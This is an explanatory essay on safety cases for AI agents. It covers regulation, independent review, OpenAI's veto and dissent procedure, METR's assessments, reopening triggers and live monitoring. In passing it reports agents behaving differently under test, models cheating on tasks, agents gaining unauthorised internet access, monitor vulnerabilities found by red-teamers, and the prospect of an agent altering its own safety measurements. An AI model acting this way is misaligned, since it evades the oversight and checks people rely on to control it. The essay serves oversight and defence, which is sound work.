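The provider of a high-risk system will have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also show that it is suitably accurate, robust and secure. Organisations that use the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. For most of the listed uses, the provider can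 assess its own compliance.

These documents would supply much of the evidence for a safety case, but the Act does not require a single argument that uses them to show the risk is tolerable. An organisation can also become the provider without building anything. If an employer uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants, and the developer did not intend it for hiring, the employer may take on the provider's duties, including documentation that only the developer could easily write. The employer should agree with the developer on how to meet these duties before using the agent this way.

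### Which agents have comparable evidence

The methods used in medicine and transport work well partly because the tasks are clearly bounded, past failures are on record, and human performance on the same job can be measured. General-purpose agents often lack all three. Developers also replace these agents quickly, whereas a fleet of driverless taxis can build up a long record under similar conditions.

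| Purpose | Limits on the task | Record of failures | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing long-term prescriptions | A list of drugs and rules | Medical records, though harm can be hard to trace to one renewal | A second doctor can judge the same requests |
| Matching invoices to orders | Known documents and a payment limit | Audits of past overpayments | Error rates of existing staff |
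| Fixing routine faults in one program | One program, but many possible changes | Past failures and withdrawn changes | Engineers' record on the same program |
| General office assistant with email and web access | Almost none | Few, since people rarely record small mistakes | No employee does the same mix of tasks |
| Unattended AI research | Almost none | Short, and often secret | Weak, because many answers are unknown |

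Prescription renewal and invoice matching come closest, followed by routine software repair if the company has kept good records and can reverse changes. Even these comparisons leave out some dangers. A fraudster who learns how an agent checks invoices can send thousands of false ones designed to pass, and past audits of human staff would not predict the loss. An agent might also recognise a test and behave differently. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, exposed in 2015, did this in official emissions tests. Engineers had programmed it to do so, but an agent might do it without anyone intending it.

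An organisation can create some of the missing evidence by dividing a broad job into narrow ones. Instead of a general office assistant, it could use one agent to match invoices and another to schedule meetings, each with only the permissions it needs. For a month, it could run each agent on the same work as staff without acting on the agent's output. A reviewer could then judge both sets of answers without knowing which came from the agent.

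## Reviewing the case, deciding, and keeping it valid

Four jobs remain after a safety case is drafted. Someone who did not write it has to look for its faults, and someone with authority has to decide whether to use the agent. While the agent is in use, staff have to check whether the case's assumptions still hold, and the organisation has to reopen the case when one fails. All four jobs are easy to neglect because by then most people involved want to start using the agent.

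### How safety cases turn into paperwork

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded that fuel had probably reached a very hot duct, a danger that came from design decisions made decades earlier. The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, and that work should have identified the danger.

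Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and a further 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. On paper the Nimrod had a hazard list, an argument and an independent check. A company that buys an AI agent could make the same mistake by assuming the agent is safe because millions of people already use the model.

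Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite this kind of failure. People who have to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, so they look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. Leveson wanted engineers to try to show how the system could be unsafe. The writers of a safety case can do some of this by listing defeaters, but a dissenter whose only job is to find faults has more reason to look hard. An outside reviewer may also have less to lose if the project stops.

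QinetiQ's failure shows that appointing an independent adviser is not enough. A simple precaution is to make each reviewer list which evidence they examined and which they took on trust. The decision-maker will then know before signing if nobody examined the test records.

### OpenAI's procedure for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability makes models more complex in unexpected ways. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, but most of the procedure would also suit a decision to deploy an agent.

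The fullest account from outside OpenAI is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The documentation it describes must cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, staff and automated tools check the training data, repair tasks in which a model could score well by cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, the team protects the model's isolated environment and the computers that host it, keeps testing those protections, and stores tamper-proof records of what agents did. For monitoring, the team must reliably catch known kinds of misbehaviour and set a deadline for responding to each high-priority alert.

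The procedure then runs roughly as follows:

1. The training team completes the documentation before it starts or continues a run.
2. Someone else writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
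4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline.
6. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, staff carry out a prepared plan to pause every affected run.
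7. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings.

OpenAI was still putting these steps into practice when it published them, and expected to revise them.

The dissenter's separate risk assessment is especially useful. If the training team puts the chance of serious harm at 1 in 10,000 and the dissenter puts it at 1 in 200, the leaders can ask which assumption explains the difference. The dissenter should come from outside the training team and should not report to anyone rewarded for finishing the run on time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that the leaders responsible for a run should be accountable for its safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. This will help only if a leader who delays a run for a good reason does at least as well in the review as one who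 finishes early.

Individual vetoes catch more flaws than a majority vote. Suppose a case has a fatal flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing it. If any of them can veto the run, the flaw gets through about 6% of the time (0.4³). If two have to agree, it gets through about 35% of the time. Individual vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound case in ten, individual vetoes block 27% of sound cases, compared with about 3% under majority voting. The extra false alarms are probably worth accepting for a run that could cause irreversible harm.

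These figures hold only if the reviewers judge independently. Three leaders who read the same summary and discuss it before forming a view may act more like one reviewer, so each should record a decision, with reasons, before they meet.

The automatic pause might not have stopped the OpenAI agent that reached the internet in September, because someone was already investigating the alert while the job kept running. The deadline should apply to resolving the alert as well as acknowledging it. OpenAI's newer automatic stop fixes this problem only for internet access.

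### Robinson's call for nuclear-style safeguards

Five days after OpenAI published the guidelines, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 launches, explained in *The Atlantic* why he had resigned from the company after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture and did not think another rule would solve the problem.

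Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, which rely on layers of backup and slow, careful planning to keep one person's error from causing a catastrophe. Robinson believes AI companies don't know how to work this way but people in other fields do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

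This is one former employee's view, but the Nimrod review supports the general point, since people who are sure of the answer can follow every step of a good procedure without learning anything. A British nuclear operator also needs a licence from a regulator, whereas everyone with a veto in OpenAI's procedure works for OpenAI, and culture alone would not fix that difference.

OpenAI could answer part of the criticism by publishing how many runs its leaders vetoed or delayed, and how often a dissenting report changed the plan. If leaders reviewed 50 runs and never changed one, outsiders would have good reason to suspect that the reviews were a formality.

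### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Buhl and colleagues recommended in 2024 that governments help develop independent organisations able to review safety cases. The evaluator METR has since worked with Anthropic under several arrangements. In a 2025 pilot, METR read internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. Two of its reviews from late 2026 differ sharply in the access METR had and in what Anthropic could remove.

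| | Review of the misalignment argument, October 2026 | Assessment of research speed, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private risk report, extensive internal data and staff |
| Anthropic's rights | To redact any part or veto publication | To redact non-public information |
| What METR could disclose | It stated that there were no redactions | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
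| What happened | Publication in full | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Better access for a reviewer does not necessarily mean better evidence for the public. Readers got the full text of the October review, even though Anthropic had more power over that text than over the November one. In November METR learned far more, so there was more that Anthropic wanted to keep private. Access has also not improved steadily, since the October review involved less access than the 2025 pilot.

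Because METR could disclose the redactions, it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know where they have to rely on METR's judgement. For its pilot at four companies in early 2026, METR similarly reported that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions except where noted. Every outside review of a safety case should include a statement like this. Otherwise, when a review mentions no weakness, readers cannot tell whether the reviewers found none or the weakness was redacted.

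On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It argues that evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and that they should neither hold shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review of the misalignment argument five days later, but had started it under the older terms.

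A reviewer can more easily avoid depending on a company for money than for access and future reviews. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. By August 2026, it had also raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But METR can't examine a company's internal systems without the company's permission, and the company could choose a more lenient reviewer next time. An agreement that covers several reports, and that the company can't end because it dislikes a conclusion, would reduce the pressure on a reviewer to be lenient.

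Reviewers also need to test safeguards, because documents may describe how a safeguard should work but not how it fails. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. Even preparing for a review can reveal problems. While assembling records to share with METR, Anthropic found the fourth case of Claude models gaining unauthorised access.

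Deep access creates a new risk, because a reviewer that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's systems, but METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. A company that gives a reviewer access to its most sensitive systems should treat the reviewer's security as one of the assumptions in its safety case.

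### Whether to publish the evidence first

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that much of this effort comes too early. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Verification needs a precise claim, and Cotra thinks companies' claims about the risk that people lose control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute. Anthropic's overall rating of its misalignment risk as "low" is an example. No company's public claims cover all the important questions, either.

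Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence and to publish as much of it as they can. Investigators would work like scientists, testing many hypotheses about how a model might be dangerous instead of checking the claims in a company's safety case. Cotra expects three benefits:

- Developers could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. They mostly learn about competitors' work from public documents, which are seldom detailed enough.
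- Scientists outside the companies could help to set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but gain less than employees do from moving fast.
- Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to hide behind a friendly one.

Anthropic's October announcement does not mention Cotra, but it gives reasons for not publishing all the evidence. Some could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives evaluators the information privately and relies on them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra accepts that investigators cannot publish everything, and considers one METR investigation fairly transparent even though METR withheld its prompts and code.

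The November assessment shows the weakness of Anthropic's solution, because outsiders had to take METR's word for the most important evidence. But a company has to decide every few months whether to use a new model, and it can't wait until the science is settled. A structured case is useful in the meantime because it shows which claims have little evidence behind them. Investigators could use those gaps to decide what to study first.

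Companies could also publish more without helping competitors much. For example, competitors would learn little about how to train a stronger model from the share of planted misbehaviour that a monitor catches, although the details of what it misses should stay private. Cotra's objection is also weaker for narrow uses, because a company can define and count late salary payments without first settling how to measure whether an AI system might seize control.

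### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Somebody still has to decide, however good the case and the review are. Barrett and colleagues worry that the existence of a safety case no longer shows that anyone understands it. In the past, people had to understand a system well to write a good case for it. Now they work under more time pressure, and an AI model can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through.

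They propose that the decision-maker produce a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case about the decision-maker. Its top-level claim is that this person understands enough to make this decision. The person has to show an understanding of four things: the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the organisation framed the decision as it did. For each, the person has to show five abilities. A manager deciding whether to approve the payroll agent might face questions like these about the safety argument.

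| Ability | Question |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why can't the agent alter the tests of its own work? |
| Reason | If reviewers had half as long for each change, which claims would lose support? |
| Predict | How many planted faults do you expect the reviewers to miss next month? |
| Challenge | Which piece of evidence would you attack first? |
| Revise | An employee has lent the agent a password. What has to change in the case? |

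The decision-maker also records what they do not understand and whether it matters. In the trial with the imaginary robotics company, this record revealed that the risk limit had not been explained. The decision-maker can also include feelings of unease in the statement, because a vague worry can lead to a defeater that nobody has stated.

Barrett and colleagues devised tests for all four subjects and all five abilities, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unknown whether people who pass make better decisions. A manager could also memorise answers that the writers or an AI model had prepared. An unscripted conversation with the person who wrote the dissenting report would be harder to fake.

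Failing the test would also be informative, because if no manager can predict what an agent will do with a certain permission, that is a good reason to withhold that permission. The customer who accepted the Nimrod safety case could have learned a lot from having to explain why so many hazards were still open.

### What should reopen a case

The decision to use an agent should come with a list of events that reopen the case, and with instructions on what to do with the agent until the review is finished. At a minimum, the list should include five kinds of event.

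| Event | Why it matters | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The test results describe a different model | Its abilities, its behaviour and any safeguard that relied on the old model's weaknesses |
| New tool | The agent can act in ways that nobody considered | The list of hazards |
| New permission | The worst possible outcome may be worse | The limits on harm, and whether staff can still undo mistakes |
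| New group of users | They may make different requests, know less about the agent or want to misuse it | Assumptions about supervision and misuse |
| Incident, including one elsewhere | An assumption may be false | Every claim that depends on that assumption |

A reopened case does not always need rewriting, particularly if the organisation has a change plan like those the FDA accepts for medical devices.

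After an incident, reviewers should look for the assumption that failed. For example, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 disproved OpenAI's assumption that its controls would keep models off the internet during a security test. In the four cases Anthropic found, a set-up mistake connected the models to the open internet. A quick check of the connection before each test could have revealed the mistake before any harm occurred.

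When an assumption fails, the owner needs to find everything that relied on it. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, so any other claim that relied on that partner's work also needed checking. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to trace every use of a misaligned model, including any training data it generated and any grading it did, so that staff can undo its influence. An organisation that buys a coding agent needs a similar record of every change the agent made, so that it knows what to repair after switching the agent off.

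The agent may not have to stop completely while the case is open. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, in response to its July incident, OpenAI tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluation, according to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Continuing smaller-scale work is reasonable only if its safety doesn't depend on the assumption in doubt. For the payroll agent, the fallback might be to let it suggest changes but not install them.

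### Dynamic safety cases

Some assumptions fail gradually, without any event to put on a list. For example, reviewers who have approved 500 good changes may start to skim. In a dynamic safety case, the owner connects claims to live measurements and sets a limit for each measurement. When a measurement crosses its limit, the software that holds the case marks the linked claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, and alerts the owner. For urgent dangers, it can also remove some of the agent's permissions.

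Suppose the case for the payroll agent assumes that reviewers miss no more than 5% of faulty changes. Each week the company plants 20 faults among the real changes and counts how many the reviewers miss. It reopens the case if they miss four or more. If the true rate is still 5%, they will miss that many by chance in about 1.6% of weeks, a little less than once a year. If the rate has risen to 20%, the company has a 59% chance of reopening the case in any one week and an 83% chance within two weeks.

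With a limit of two missed faults, the company would detect the decline sooner, but it would also get a false alarm in about a quarter of weeks, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The company therefore has to accept slower warnings, accept more false alarms, or plant more faults. It should choose before it sees the results, for the same reason that it should set its tolerable risk in advance.

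Missing data should count as an alarm. If approval records stop arriving, the company no longer knows whether anyone is checking the agent's work. The agent must also be unable to change the measurements, because a misaligned agent could alter them to make its safety case still appear valid.

Live measurements work best for things that happen often, such as approvals, blocked actions and missed faults. They can't show directly that the chance of a disaster has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, and there is no measurement of whether a model is scheming. A case that depends on claims like these needs an expiry date. If it covers three months, it should lapse after three months even if every measurement looks normal, and the agent should lose its permissions unless someone has reviewed the case and approved it again. A different person should write the dissenting report each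 time, because the previous dissenter may have grown used to the answers.
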